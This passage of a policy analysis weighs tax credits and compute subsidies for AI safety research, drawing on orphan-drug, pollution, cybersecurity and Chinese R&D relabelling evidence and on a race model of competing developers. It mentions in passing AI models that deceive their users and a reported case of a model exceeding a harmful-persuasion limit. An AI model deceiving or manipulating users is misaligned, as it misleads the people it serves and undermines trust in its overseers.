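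To measure the Act's effect, Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, counted new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and for 148 diseases that were uncommon but too widespread to qualify. For the rare diseases, his yearly counts average 11 new trials before 1984 and 72 afterwards. Trials for the other diseases also rose, from 19 a year to 70. If trials for the rare diseases had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 41 a year. The actual number was 76% higher. Yin's statistical model gives 68%, and Pacific Research Institute (2017), a think tank, quotes 69% from the version he published in 2008.

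The estimate has weaknesses. Yin had only three years of data from before 1984, and trials for rare diseases were already growing faster than the others in those years. If companies moved trials from the slightly more common diseases to the rare ones, the comparison counts each move twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. In a separate check, new trials for six diseases fell by 30% relative to trials for similar diseases after the six outgrew the limit and lost their rare status. The sample is small, but each disease lost its status for reasons that had little to do with companies' research plans.

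A rise of 68% allows a rough estimate of the additionality ratio. Suppose that companies would have run 100 trials without the credit and ran 168 with it, at $1 million each. The credit cost the public $84 million and produced $68 million of additional trials, a ratio of 0.81. About 60% of the money went to trials that companies would have run anyway. This assumes that every company claimed the credit and that the credit alone caused the rise, although other parts of the Act probably helped.

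The effect was much weaker for the rarest diseases. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin reports a lasting rise in trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a one-off increase in the number of drugs for the rarest. Companies probably tested drugs they had already discovered and then stopped.

A tax credit lowers the cost of a trial but does not create customers. Suppose trials of a drug cost $100 million. Without a credit, the company will run them only if it expects the drug to earn more than $100 million. A 50% credit lowers that threshold to $50 million, and a 25% credit lowers it to $75 million. A drug that would earn $60 million is therefore worth testing only with the larger credit, and one that would earn $30 million is not worth testing with either. If the drug would earn $150 million, the company receives a credit for trials it would have run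 anyway.

The United States cut the orphan drug tax credit from 50% to 25% in its 2017 tax law. Companies had claimed an estimated $2.3 billion that year, according to Bagley and colleagues, and RAPS, an association of medical regulation professionals, reported that Congress expected the cut to save $32.5 billion over ten years. The House of Representatives had wanted to abolish the credit. FDAnews' *House Tax Reform Bill Axes Orphan Drug Research Tax Credit* cites a 2015 estimate that, without the credit, companies would have produced a third fewer orphan drugs over the previous 30 years. The estimate came from a biotechnology trade association and a patients' organisation, both of which wanted to keep the credit. BioCentury's *Not so bad* reported that drug developers and policy scholars expected the cut to do little harm, because stronger incentives remained and American prices for orphan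 drugs were still high.

The two predictions can both be right, because prices have changed. In the insurance data that Bagley and colleagues analysed, orphan drugs rose from 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs between 1995 and 2005 to 20.6% between 2006 and 2016. When a drug for a small group of patients can be very profitable, more companies will develop one without a subsidy. Bagley and colleagues therefore doubt that the Act still leads to many drugs that would not otherwise exist. A subsidy can lose its additionality even if its rules stay the same and companies follow them.

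### Common diseases in rare pieces

A company whose drug treats a common disease can still qualify for the credit by seeking approval to treat only some of the patients. Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained orphan status for a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is not rare, but fewer than 200,000 Americans have the late-stage form. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, so a company could claim the credit for a small group and later sell to a much larger one. Yin calls this balkanisation. He uses Titan as an illustration and does not claim to know its motives.

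A narrow approval can also have a good medical reason, since some drugs only work for certain patients. Yin tested whether companies were only identifying genuine subtypes or were dividing diseases to get the credit. The share of trials for qualifying subgroups rose sharply for diseases just above the 200,000 limit and fell steadily for those above 500,000. This is what one would expect if companies were dividing diseases, because the larger the disease, the more a company loses by being unable to advertise its drug to most of the patients. Genuine subtypes should be most numerous in the most widespread diseases.

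His other evidence supports the same conclusion. When the six diseases lost their rare status, trials for rare subgroups of those diseases nearly quadrupled. Doctors prescribed drugs for subgroups of common diseases at least three times as often as other orphan drugs with an approved market of the same size. These drugs were also 32% less likely to contain a new active substance. Drugs for subgroups of diseases that were already rare, where dividing the disease brought no tax advantage, were as novel as other orphan drugs.

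The published version of *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009) attributes half of the Act's total effect on R&D to subgroups of more common diseases. Yin estimates that companies would have done 10% of this subgroup research without the Act. On these figures, about 5% of the apparent effect was relabelling. The rest of the subgroup research was new, but some of it served patient groups large enough to attract companies anyway. Relabelling therefore cost much less than the credits for genuine rare-disease trials that companies would have run without any subsidy.

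Drug trials may be unusually hard to fake, because a company has to name a disease, recruit patients and report to a regulator. Ordinary research spending is easier to fake, as Chinese firms showed when a tax cut rewarded it. Yin suggests charging a company a fee once sales to patients the subsidy wasn't meant for pass a certain level, but notes that the fee would discourage companies from finding valuable new uses for their drugs.

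### The credit and the exclusive right to sell

The Act also gave the maker of an orphan drug seven years of exclusivity, during which nobody else could sell the same drug for the same disease. The credit is push funding, while exclusivity is pull funding because only approved drugs receive it. Taxpayers pay for the credit, and patients and insurers pay for exclusivity through higher prices.

Yin may have been too quick to leave exclusivity out of his model. He did so because most orphan drugs had patents, which give stronger protection. But Bagley and colleagues cite a study of orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, which covers most of Yin's period, and for half of those drugs exclusivity lasted longer than any patent. The share had fallen to 18% among drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. In the early years, then, exclusivity gave many companies protection they would not otherwise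 have had.

Companies gained the tax credit and exclusivity together, and the six diseases that outgrew the limit lost both together. Yin's 68% therefore measures the effect of the whole Act, and the additionality ratio of 0.81 is probably too high for the credit alone. Exclusivity can affect research without a tax credit. Zhao (2025) studied a law that roughly doubled the exclusivity period for certain antibiotics and found increases in patents, early laboratory work and late-stage trials. The 2017 tax law halved the credit for orphan drugs but left their seven years of exclusivity in place. Comparing trials before and after that cut would show the credit's own effect better than studying the original Act, provided that the comparison allowed for rising prices.

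### How narrowly to direct safety research

A safety funder can conclude from this that money tied to a goal moves research towards it. Companies ran many more trials for rare diseases when the government paid part of the cost, and fewer for diseases that stopped qualifying. This does not prove Arbel's point that a credit can redirect research at companies that are already rich, because Yin counted trials by disease, not by company. Small biotechnology firms, which are more likely to be short of money, may have run many of the additional trials.

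How much quality suffers seems to depend on how narrowly the funder directs the work. The Air Force's set topics described a product and did not increase patents or military contracts. The orphan drug credit specified a group of patients and let companies choose the treatment. According to Bagley and colleagues, half of the orphan drugs approved in the United States were the first of their kind, a much higher rate than among other drugs. This suggests that a funder should name the harm to prevent and let firms choose the method. For example, a funder of AI safety could ask for better ways to detect a model that deceives its users, without prescribing a particular test.

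A subsidy with a broad goal needs a clear rule for what qualifies, and safety research has no equivalent of a patient count. Even when a patient count set the limit, companies found profitable cases that only just qualified. A developer could similarly choose the safety projects that also make its product more attractive. Some of these projects would be worthwhile, but many would have gone ahead without a subsidy.

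The orphan drug credit also worked in a market where a successful drug had buyers. A credit for half the cost was enough for diseases with a fair number of patients, but it achieved little for the rarest ones. Research that makes a chatbot more reliable is like research on the more common of these diseases, and research to prevent a rare catastrophe is like research on the rarest. A partial credit would therefore probably do least for research to prevent rare catastrophes, which developers already have the weakest reason to fund.

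## How safety spending is measured and misreported

A tax credit for safety research pays a share of what the firm reports as safety spending. The firm has to separate this spending from production spending, although the same engineer, test or machine often serves both purposes. Accountants call such an expense a joint cost, and the method of dividing it can change the subsidy severalfold.

### Three ways to divide a joint cost

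Suppose a factory needs a new metal press. The cheapest suitable one costs £80,000 and has no guard. Another makes the same parts at the same speed, but stops when a worker's hand comes too close, and costs £100,000. Without a subsidy, the factory would buy the cheaper press. The government now offers to pay half of any safety spending.

Suppose a factory buys a safer press for £100,000. It could report the whole price as safety spending, because the press protects workers. It could report only the £20,000 it paid above the price of the cheapest unsafe press. Or it could estimate how much of the press's purpose is safety, say 40%, and report £40,000.

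| Method | Reported safety spending | Subsidy at 50% | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost | £100,000 | £50,000 | 0.4 |
| Extra cost over the unsafe design | £20,000 | £10,000 | 2 |
| Share of purpose | £40,000 | £20,000 | 1 |

If a factory buys a safe press for £100,000 instead of an unsafe one for £80,000, it adds £20,000 of safety spending. Under the whole-cost method, a £50,000 subsidy reduces what the factory pays to £50,000, which is £30,000 less than the unsafe press would have cost. Most of the subsidy therefore supports ordinary production. The ratio of added safety spending to subsidy is 0.4, but an evaluator who also counted the whole price as safety spending would report a ratio of 2.

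The extra-cost method comes closest to measuring what the factory gave up for safety. Its high ratio depends on the factory buying the safe press, which costs £10,000 more than the unsafe one even after the subsidy. The method also needs the price of a machine the factory did not buy, and no such price exists if every manufacturer fits a guard as standard. If the safe press is also faster, part of the £20,000 price difference paid for output. A factory that wants a larger subsidy can name a cheaper unsafe press for comparison.

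The percentage of a purchase's purpose that managers attribute to safety is easier to report, but it is an opinion. If they raise their estimate for a £100,000 press from 40% to 60%, the subsidy rises by £10,000, and no one can disprove the estimate from an invoice. Some surveys use a simpler rule and count the whole price if safety was the primary purpose, and nothing otherwise. Under that rule, the press would add nothing to reported safety spending at 40% and £100,000 at 60%.

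### What older surveys counted

Pollution control raises the same problem, and the US government began trying to measure spending on it in 1973. Its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures survey (PACE) collects factories' capital and operating costs. According to WaterWorld's *New report on pollution reduction costs of U.S. manufacturers* (2008), manufacturers spent $5.9 billion on capital in 2005, less than 5% of their new capital spending, and $20.7 billion on operations, less than 1% of their revenue. As *PACE Survey Background, Applications and Data Quality Issues* explains, the survey covers both voluntary and legally required work, so the totals don't show how much of the spending was caused by regulation.

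The Census Bureau ran the survey almost every year until 1994, then stopped for lack of money. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for a new version covering 1999. According to *A Change of PACE*, the new survey's definitions were so different that even basic items such as operating costs could not be compared directly with earlier years. A government that redefined safety spending in the year it introduced a subsidy would lose its baseline in the same way.

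EPA then had the survey redesigned and tested. Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, examined the first 1,217 responses to a trial, most of them from heavily polluting industries. About 13% of the plants reported no operating costs for pollution control. Some of these were offices, not working power stations, but Becker and Shadbegian suspected that other plants' answers were untruthful.

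Becker and Shadbegian also looked at 444 plants that had answered in both 1994 and 2004. Adjusted for inflation, their reported spending was about a fifth lower on average in 2004. Reported wages and energy costs had risen, while contract work had fallen by 46% and materials by 26%. The plants may have changed how they controlled pollution. But the new form was less explicit about what to include, and Becker and Shadbegian thought that plants might have left out some costs they used to report. The final version of the form listed eligible items, gave worked examples, and reminded plants to report "incremental costs", the survey's term for extra costs over a standard design.

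Asking plants for percentages worked badly in the trial. When asked what share of their spending concerned hazardous pollutants, many answered between 0% and 5%, but 50% and 100% were also common. Becker and Shadbegian concluded that many plants had ignored the definition they were given, and the question was dropped. Removing a question can also distort the answers to others. Oil refineries had spent heavily on reformulating petrol, though few other industries had comparable costs. Nobody planned to publish the answers to the survey's question about product redesign, but it was kept because refineries might otherwise have reported this money under another heading.

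In the most thorough check, an engineer and an economist visited each of 18 plants that had volunteered, inspected its equipment and made their own estimate of its costs to compare with the plant's answers. A government could hardly do this for all 20,400 factories in the 2005 survey, but it could for a handful of frontier developers if they let the inspectors in.

In the 1970s the publisher McGraw-Hill surveyed American companies about their capital spending on employees' safety and health. Capital spending is easy to find in a company's accounts, but it leaves out working time, which makes up much of the cost of safety. A company that replaced an expensive machine guard with better training would appear to have cut its safety spending.

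### Security as a share of the IT budget

Computer security is closer to the work of AI developers, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, regularly surveys spending on it. For *NIS Investments 2025*, Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) surveyed 1,080 organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health. The median organisation spent €1.5 million on security in 2024, and security took up 9% of the median IT budget.

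The 9% is the share of IT spending that the typical organisation devoted to security. Across all the organisations combined, the share was about 7%, since average security spending was €6.9 million and average IT spending was €94.6 million. The largest spenders evidently devoted a smaller share to security. A government that required firms to match "the industry's share" would have to specify which figure it meant.

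Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Industrial Cyber's *ENISA reports on cybersecurity investments, impact of NIS directive* reported that the share fell from 7.7% to 6.7% in the 2022 edition, with a warning that events such as the pandemic might have affected the averages. Two years later, ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* put the share at 9%, based on 1,350 organisations, including manufacturers. Because the sample changes between editions, the share can change even if no organisation changes its budget.

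A share can also fall while spending rises. Security staff made up 10.6% of IT staff in the latest survey, the lowest proportion so far. The median security team had grown slightly, so Philippou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to faster growth in IT teams. They also think organisations were spending more of their security budgets on technology and outsourcing, which a staff count does not include.

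Respondents estimate all these figures themselves. The survey question in the *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* is about an "estimated" security budget that includes equipment, software, staff, contractors and outsourcing. It has no rule for counting an engineer who splits the day between running a network and protecting it, so two identical organisations could report different budgets in good faith.

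Even an accurate budget does not show what the money achieved. In the same survey, 30% of organisations had not assessed or tested their security in the past 12 months, and 28% took more than three months to fix critical weaknesses. When asked for up to three main reasons for their spending, 70% included compliance with regulations. Some of that spending improved security, but a firm can also comply on paper without fixing a known weakness.

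### How Chinese firms relabelled their overheads

Research and development (R&D) has a firmer definition than safety. The Frascati Manual, a guide to R&D statistics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires R&D to be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Inventing a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model could qualify, but running an established test before each release probably would not. But the definition does not distinguish safety research from other research, and firms still have to apply it to their own accounts.

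A tax cut in China gave firms a strong reason to define R&D loosely. After a 2008 reform, the standard tax rate on profits was 25%, but firms that the government certified as high-tech paid 15%. To qualify, a firm had to spend at least a set share of its sales on R&D. A large firm that spent 2.9% got nothing, but at 3% it could cut the tax rate on all its profits by ten percentage points. This is a threshold-conditioned subsidy, like the £30 offer to the example firm with a £100 budget.

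*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Many firms reported R&D just above the threshold for their own size, with no similar cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms did not cluster before the reform, when they already had low tax rates, but began to once they needed the certificate to keep a low rate.

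Clustering at the threshold shows that firms responded to the tax cut, but not whether they did more research. Chen and colleagues could test this because Chinese accounts list R&D within administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and office equipment. If a firm relabels an office manager's salary as research, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. The researchers therefore checked whether those other expenses dropped suddenly at the threshold.

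| Firm's yearly sales | R&D required, as a share of sales | Average rise in reported R&D, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses, as a share of sales | Drop as a share of required R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% | 23% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% | 33% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% | 26% |

The rises are averages for all firms near each threshold, including those that did not respond to it. The drops occurred only at the threshold that applied to firms of each size, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales or moved other kinds of expense. But firms chose whether to aim for the threshold, and those that did may already have had lower office costs. Some may also have checked their accounts more carefully and found genuine research spending that they had previously recorded as administration.

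Chen and colleagues built a model of how firms decide between doing real research and relabelling other spending as R&D, and fitted it to the data on large firms. In the model, relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported, ranging from 4% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth. Firms with few good research projects relabelled most, because real research would have been expensive for them. The main results hardly changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses had causes other than relabelling.

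Relabelling made up a larger share of the increase in reported R&D than of the total. For example, if a firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan reports exactly the required 30 million and 24.2% of that is relabelled, its real R&D is 22.7 million. If the tax cut raised its real R&D by 16.4%, as it did for the median firm in the model, the firm would have spent about 19.5 million without the cut. Its reported R&D therefore rose by 10.5 million and its real R&D by only 3.2 million, so about 70% of the reported increase was relabelling. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. Chen, Liu and colleagues, using an earlier method in a 2018 working paper, estimated that relabelling was about 30% of the increase. It is therefore much less certain how much of the increase was relabelling than that relabelling occurred.

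Firms had to pass a special audit to get the certificate, but some still relabelled other expenses as research. The tax authority keeps invoices from both sides of a sale, which makes it hard to invent an expense. But an office manager's salary relabelled as research is a real expense, so the auditor has to decide whether the work was research, which is much harder than checking that somebody was paid.

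Misreported spending also distorts studies of what research achieves. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by 9%. Counting office costs as research would make that return look lower. Similarly, counting ordinary engineering as safety work could make safety work seem to prevent few accidents.

### Why a threshold can survive relabelling better than a credit

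A tax credit is not necessarily safer than a threshold, even though relabelling can let firms collect a threshold's subsidy without doing more research. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare the Chinese threshold with an American-style credit of 20% on R&D above the firm's normal level. They measured the tax revenue lost relative to the rise in genuine research, so a lower figure is better. The threshold scored 2.5. The credit scored about 0.15 if firms relabelled nothing and 4.13 if they relabelled 24% of what they reported.

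The credit did so badly because it gave firms only a small reason to do more research but paid them for every yuan they relabelled. The two schemes cost the same when firms relabelled about 14% under the credit. Whether a country's firms relabel more or less than that depends partly on its auditors. The tax authority has to spread its checks across all firms with R&D under a credit, since any of them can claim it, but has fewer firms to check under a demanding threshold.

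A bigger reward also leads to more relabelling. In the model, with the threshold at 6% of sales, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raises the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. A generous subsidy still produces more genuine research than a small one, but it attracts firms with worse projects and more reason to relabel.

### What can be counted at an AI developer

Outsiders can try to measure a developer's safety effort by its spending, staff, computing power or publications. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense, but not how much of it was for safety, so a stock market listing would not by itself reveal a developer's safety budget. A voluntary figure would depend on how the company divided costs shared between safety and other work.

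Public research grants show how much that choice matters, because anyone can read their descriptions. In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, estimated how much of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding supported "trustworthy AI". FAS drew a random sample of 500 computer science grants from 2018 to 2022, removed those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by hand, counting work on robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy as trustworthy AI.

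| What counts as trustworthy AI | Share of AI funding |
|---|---|
| Programmes devoted to it | About 2.5% |
| Grants with trustworthy AI as the main purpose | About 10% to 15% |
| Grants with trustworthy AI as any purpose | About 18% |

The first figure comes from about $20 million a year in special programmes, out of nearly $800 million for AI research across the whole foundation. The other two cover only its computer science directorate, which may explain part of the difference. The share also depends on which topics count as safety. Robustness received about 6% of the money and interpretability about 2%, so leaving out fairness and privacy would give a total of about 8%. FAS read only titles and abstracts and describes many of its decisions as judgement calls. These grants went mainly to academic researchers, so they are not evidence about companies' own budgets, but a developer could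 change its reported share just as much by choosing which topics to count, without hiding anything.

Counting safety staff avoids the problem of valuing equipment, but the count depends on job titles, which may not match the work people do. If a company dissolves a safety team and moves its members to product teams, the count may fall to zero even if they continue the same work, or stay the same if they keep their titles but start building products. The count also excludes outside testers. As with security teams in Europe, a developer that outsources safety work will seem to be doing less.

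Computing power is a convenient measure of safety spending because companies already track its use for their own purposes. Internal records can show which team ran a job and for how long. But a training run that makes a model both more useful and less dangerous is a joint cost. Some safety work also needs little computing power. Ten people investigating how criminals might misuse a model may use less in a year than one large experiment uses in a day, so a low share of computing power does not always mean a low share of effort.

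Outsiders can count a company's publications without its help, but the count is an unreliable measure of safety spending. A paper may take a week or two years to produce, and a developer may keep a finding secret because it would help attackers or competitors. Researchers can also present a paper as safety research by adding a few sentences to its abstract, and a subsidy paid per paper would reward this practice.

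None of these measures shows whether safety staff had enough time for their work. According to *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch reportedly found that the model exceeded the company's limit for harmful persuasion. If the company had delayed the launch, the same testers might have found this beforehand with the same budget.

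### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Arbel says OpenAI broke one of the few safety commitments that outsiders could in principle have checked against a number. In 2023 the company promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to a new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. By Arbel's account, the team later had only 1% to 2%.

OpenAI promised the team a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 20% of what the company had secured when it made the promise. ARI describes this as 20% of OpenAI's "compute budget", which could easily mean 20% of whatever OpenAI had in later years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units at the time of the promise, and so owed the team 20. If it later secured 1,000 units, it could have kept the promise by giving the team only 2% of the total.

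Arbel does not explain what his 1% to 2% is a percentage of. Growth alone is unlikely to account for so low a figure, because OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, which left little time for a tenfold increase. One of the team's two leaders, both of whom resigned, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This supports the claim of a shortfall but does not establish its size.

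A government that wanted to subsidise such a promise would have to specify several things that OpenAI's wording left open: the total on which the 20% was based, the date by which the team should receive it, and whether old or low-priority machines counted as much as the newest ones. The company would also have to keep records by team and show them to an outsider. Without such records, an employee's complaint or a leaked figure may be the only evidence that a company has broken its promise.

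### When safety work makes a model more capable

Even perfect records of the computing power a team used would not show whether its work counted as safety, because the same work can also serve commercial ends. Training a model to follow instructions can make it obey a rule against helping criminals, and also makes it more useful to customers. Interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its answers, could reveal that the model is deceiving its users, or show engineers how to make it solve harder problems. Work on reliability prevents accidents and also helps firms sell their products.

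Suppose a developer spends $10 million training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Training it only to follow instructions would have cost $8 million. The whole-cost method counts $10 million as safety spending, and the extra-cost method counts $2 million. For a subsidy, the extra cost should be measured against the cheapest model the developer could sell. The developer could argue for comparing it with a model trained to do neither, which would raise the extra cost to $10 million, but hardly anyone would buy that model.

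Paying for results has the same problem. Arbel notes that studies have found many safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, to be closely correlated with general capability. Suppose a new model answers 80% of a test's questions truthfully, up from 60% for the old one. If a model of the same general ability would have scored 78% without special safety work, that work added only 2 of the 20 points. A milestone payment for reaching 80% would mostly reward the developer for building a more capable model.

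Users are better off with a truthful model whatever made it truthful, but a developer with paying customers would probably have made most of the improvement without the subsidy. The overlap therefore matters more for judging whether the subsidy made a model safer than for judging whether the model is safe. A funder could reduce the problem by rewarding only the gain over models of similar capability, or by paying for work that has little commercial use.

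### Whether relabelling would pay

Arbel accepts that separating safety work from capability work is a serious difficulty for his proposed tax credit. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so the possibility of extra money from a modest safety subsidy would not change much. He argues that elaborate schemes to redirect the subsidy would be economically irrational, especially given the damage to a developer's reputation if someone found out.

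The Chinese firms simply moved ordinary expenses from one line of their accounts to another. Chen and colleagues estimate that this relabelling cost firms, on average, 9.8% of the research spending it allowed them to avoid. If an AI developer faced the same cost, relabelling $100 million of product work would cost it $9.8 million. A 25% credit, the rate that ARI proposes, would pay the developer up to $25 million, for a gain of about $15 million, while a 5% credit would pay $5 million, less than the relabelling would cost.

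Arbel's word "modest" therefore matters, but a low rate would not end relabelling. In the Chinese model, a small exaggeration costs a firm very little and the cost rises steeply as the exaggeration grows, so even a small credit could make it worthwhile to relabel a few per cent of spending. The Chinese reward was unusually large, since reaching the threshold cut the tax on all of a firm's profits.

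Other differences favour Arbel. A mid-sized Chinese manufacturer has little public reputation to lose, while journalists and former employees watch frontier developers closely. There are also so few frontier developers that a tax authority could examine each one in detail, and in Chen and colleagues' account, such scrutiny is what makes relabelling expensive. But the authority could not use their statistical method, because a handful of companies is too few to form a visible cluster at a threshold. Inspectors would have to follow individual projects and ask what the engineers were doing before the subsidy began.

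The risk to a firm's reputation best deters claims that are plainly false, such as counting an office manager as a researcher. But a developer that reports its work on making models follow instructions as safety spending has a reasonable argument, and many safety researchers would agree with at least part of it. The developer could truthfully claim the credit for work it had always planned to do, without adding anything to safety.

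## How subsidies act when AI developers compete

A subsidy to one AI developer might make its rivals less careful, whereas a subsidy for machine guards in one factory does not have this effect on the factory next door. If one company gets subsidised computing power and trains a stronger model, a rival that fears losing customers may shorten its own safety tests. Evaluators who studied only the subsidised company would miss this effect.

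Nobody appears to have measured how competing AI developers respond to a safety subsidy. The evidence consists of mathematical models, whose results differ partly because of different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and who suffers from it.

### A race with a shared disaster

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Let *X*ₚ be the computing power a developer spends on performance and *X*ₛ the amount it spends on safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are then

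*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly results respond to more computing power. If the exponent is 0.5, four times the computing power doubles the result. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance improves. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes safety easier to achieve.

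The number *s* is a developer's odds of not causing a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whoever is ahead. If two developers each have a 90% chance of not causing one, the chance that neither does is 81%.

A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' performance. The winner receives a prize, which the model counts as 1, but only if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every developer an amount *d*. Each developer tries to maximise

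(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × *d*) − cost of computing power

Higher performance raises a developer's chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances. If *θ* is positive, it also makes a disaster more likely for everyone.

### When cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe

Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

*s* = (*A* ÷ *B*^*θ*) × *X*ₛ^*α* × *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*)

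A developer that multiplies both inputs by *c* therefore multiplies its safety by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). If *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, the exponent is negative, and the developer becomes less safe even though its safety work has grown in proportion. When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is *θ* = 1. Doubling both inputs then multiplies safety by 0.93 if *θ* is 1.2, and by 1.19 if *θ* is 0.5.

Developers can change the proportions when computing power gets cheaper, but the payoff formula implies that, at any given level of safety, identical developers facing half the price would want exactly twice as much computing power for each purpose. The dividing line is therefore the same, and cheaper computing power for all lowers safety if *θ* is above *α*/*β* and raises it if *θ* is below. Jensen and colleagues checked this and their other results by solving the model for many combinations of values,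 but warn that these checks are not strict proofs.

Solving the model for two identical developers shows how large the effects might be. Suppose that *α* and *β* are 0.5, that each developer would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and that each initially has a 10% chance of causing one. The government then pays half the price of some of their computing power.

| What the government subsidises | Chance of no disaster if *θ* = 1.2 | Chance of no disaster if *θ* = 0.5 |
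|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| All computing power, one developer | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| All computing power, both developers | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| Only computing power for safety, both developers | 83.0% | 84.5% |

When *θ* is 1.2, subsidising all computing power for both developers doubles their safety spending. The additionality ratio is about 0.7, which would look good in an evaluation. But the subsidy also raises their spending on performance by 88% and makes a disaster slightly more likely. A rise in safety spending therefore does not by itself show that a subsidy has made AI development safer.

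When only one developer gets the subsidy, that developer also doubles its safety spending, and its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 90.2%. Its rival spends about 3% less on safety and slightly more on performance, so the rival's chance falls to 89.8%, which almost exactly offsets the subsidized developer's gain.

Subsidising only safety work does better than subsidising everything at either value of *θ*, and when *θ* is 1.2 it costs the government over a third less. But competition between developers offsets much of the benefit. Lower risk makes the prize more likely to be paid and extra performance less dangerous, so each developer spends about a third more on performance. Had that spending stayed constant, the chance of avoiding a disaster would have risen to 85.4% instead of 83.0%.

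### Free computing power can act as cash

Cheap computing power is untargeted support, but it does not always work like a cash grant. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can buy as much computing power as they want at the going price, so a cash grant doesn't affect their choices. A discount on every unit does, because it makes both safety and performance cheaper.

A government that offers free computing power usually limits the amount. Suppose a developer would buy 100,000 hours on a large computer and the government gives it 10,000 hours free. The developer can buy 90,000 hours instead and do what it had planned. Any additional hour still costs the same, so the free hours have the same effect as cash, like a matching grant whose ceiling the firm has already reached.

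Such a programme would therefore do little for safety at the largest developers, but it would not make them race harder either. A small developer that could not otherwise afford 10,000 hours would do more of everything. Whether that makes it safer depends on *θ*, as with a discount.

### Which developer to help

Jensen and colleagues find that a government can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as it likes by giving one developer a large enough discount on computing power, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. The subsidised developer's rivals can then hardly compete, so it no longer needs to put performance first and can use the discounted computing power for safety.

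But a discount that falls short of that point can lower safety, so a government that ran out of money halfway might do more harm than if it had never started. The result assumes that the prize does not grow with performance. A developer that wanted a stronger AI model for its own sake, or could earn more from one, would keep working on performance even without a serious rival. The analysis also leaves out other harms a dominant company could do.

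The best use of a moderate subsidy depends on how the developers differ. Jensen and colleagues take a case in which one developer is twice as productive at performance work and the government can halve the price of safety for either. When *θ* is low, it is better to help the less productive developer, because both are willing to invest in safety and a narrower gap keeps the less productive one from neglecting it. A narrower gap makes both neglect safety when *θ* is high, so it is better to help the more productive developer, whose lead lets it spend more on safety. In their example, if *θ* is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither.

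In one version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Subsidizing the more cautious developer then makes a disaster less likely if the other thinks safety is trivially easy, but can make a disaster more likely if their views differ only a little.

The advice often reverses when the cautious developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Jensen's blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* finds that charging such a developer more than its rival for computing power is usually safer. In his examples, this holds even if the cautious developer is better at safety work. A developer that fears disaster less will cut safety sharply when it falls behind, while the cautious one will not.

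Jensen is not sure what drives this result, but he suspects it comes from the assumption that nobody can drop out of the race. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the leader can cause a disaster, and a developer that cannot lead stops competing. A subsidy to the cautious developer could then remove its reckless rival from the race, whereas in Jensen's model it makes the rival take more risks. A government would need to know whether rivals would drop out or take more risks before it gave computing power to the developer with the best reputation.

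### Paying for a level of safety

Jensen later compared three alternatives to general computing subsidies in work with the same two co-authors. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, his summary of that work, describes

- a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, provided that an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set level of safety
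- a penalty for developers that fail to reach that level.

All three promote safety better than a general computing subsidy. Certification and penalties can achieve much more safety than the subsidy for safety research alone, and at a much lower cost. It is hard to tell how large these differences are or which values of *θ* they require, because the full paper does not appear to be public, though Jensen offers to send it on request.

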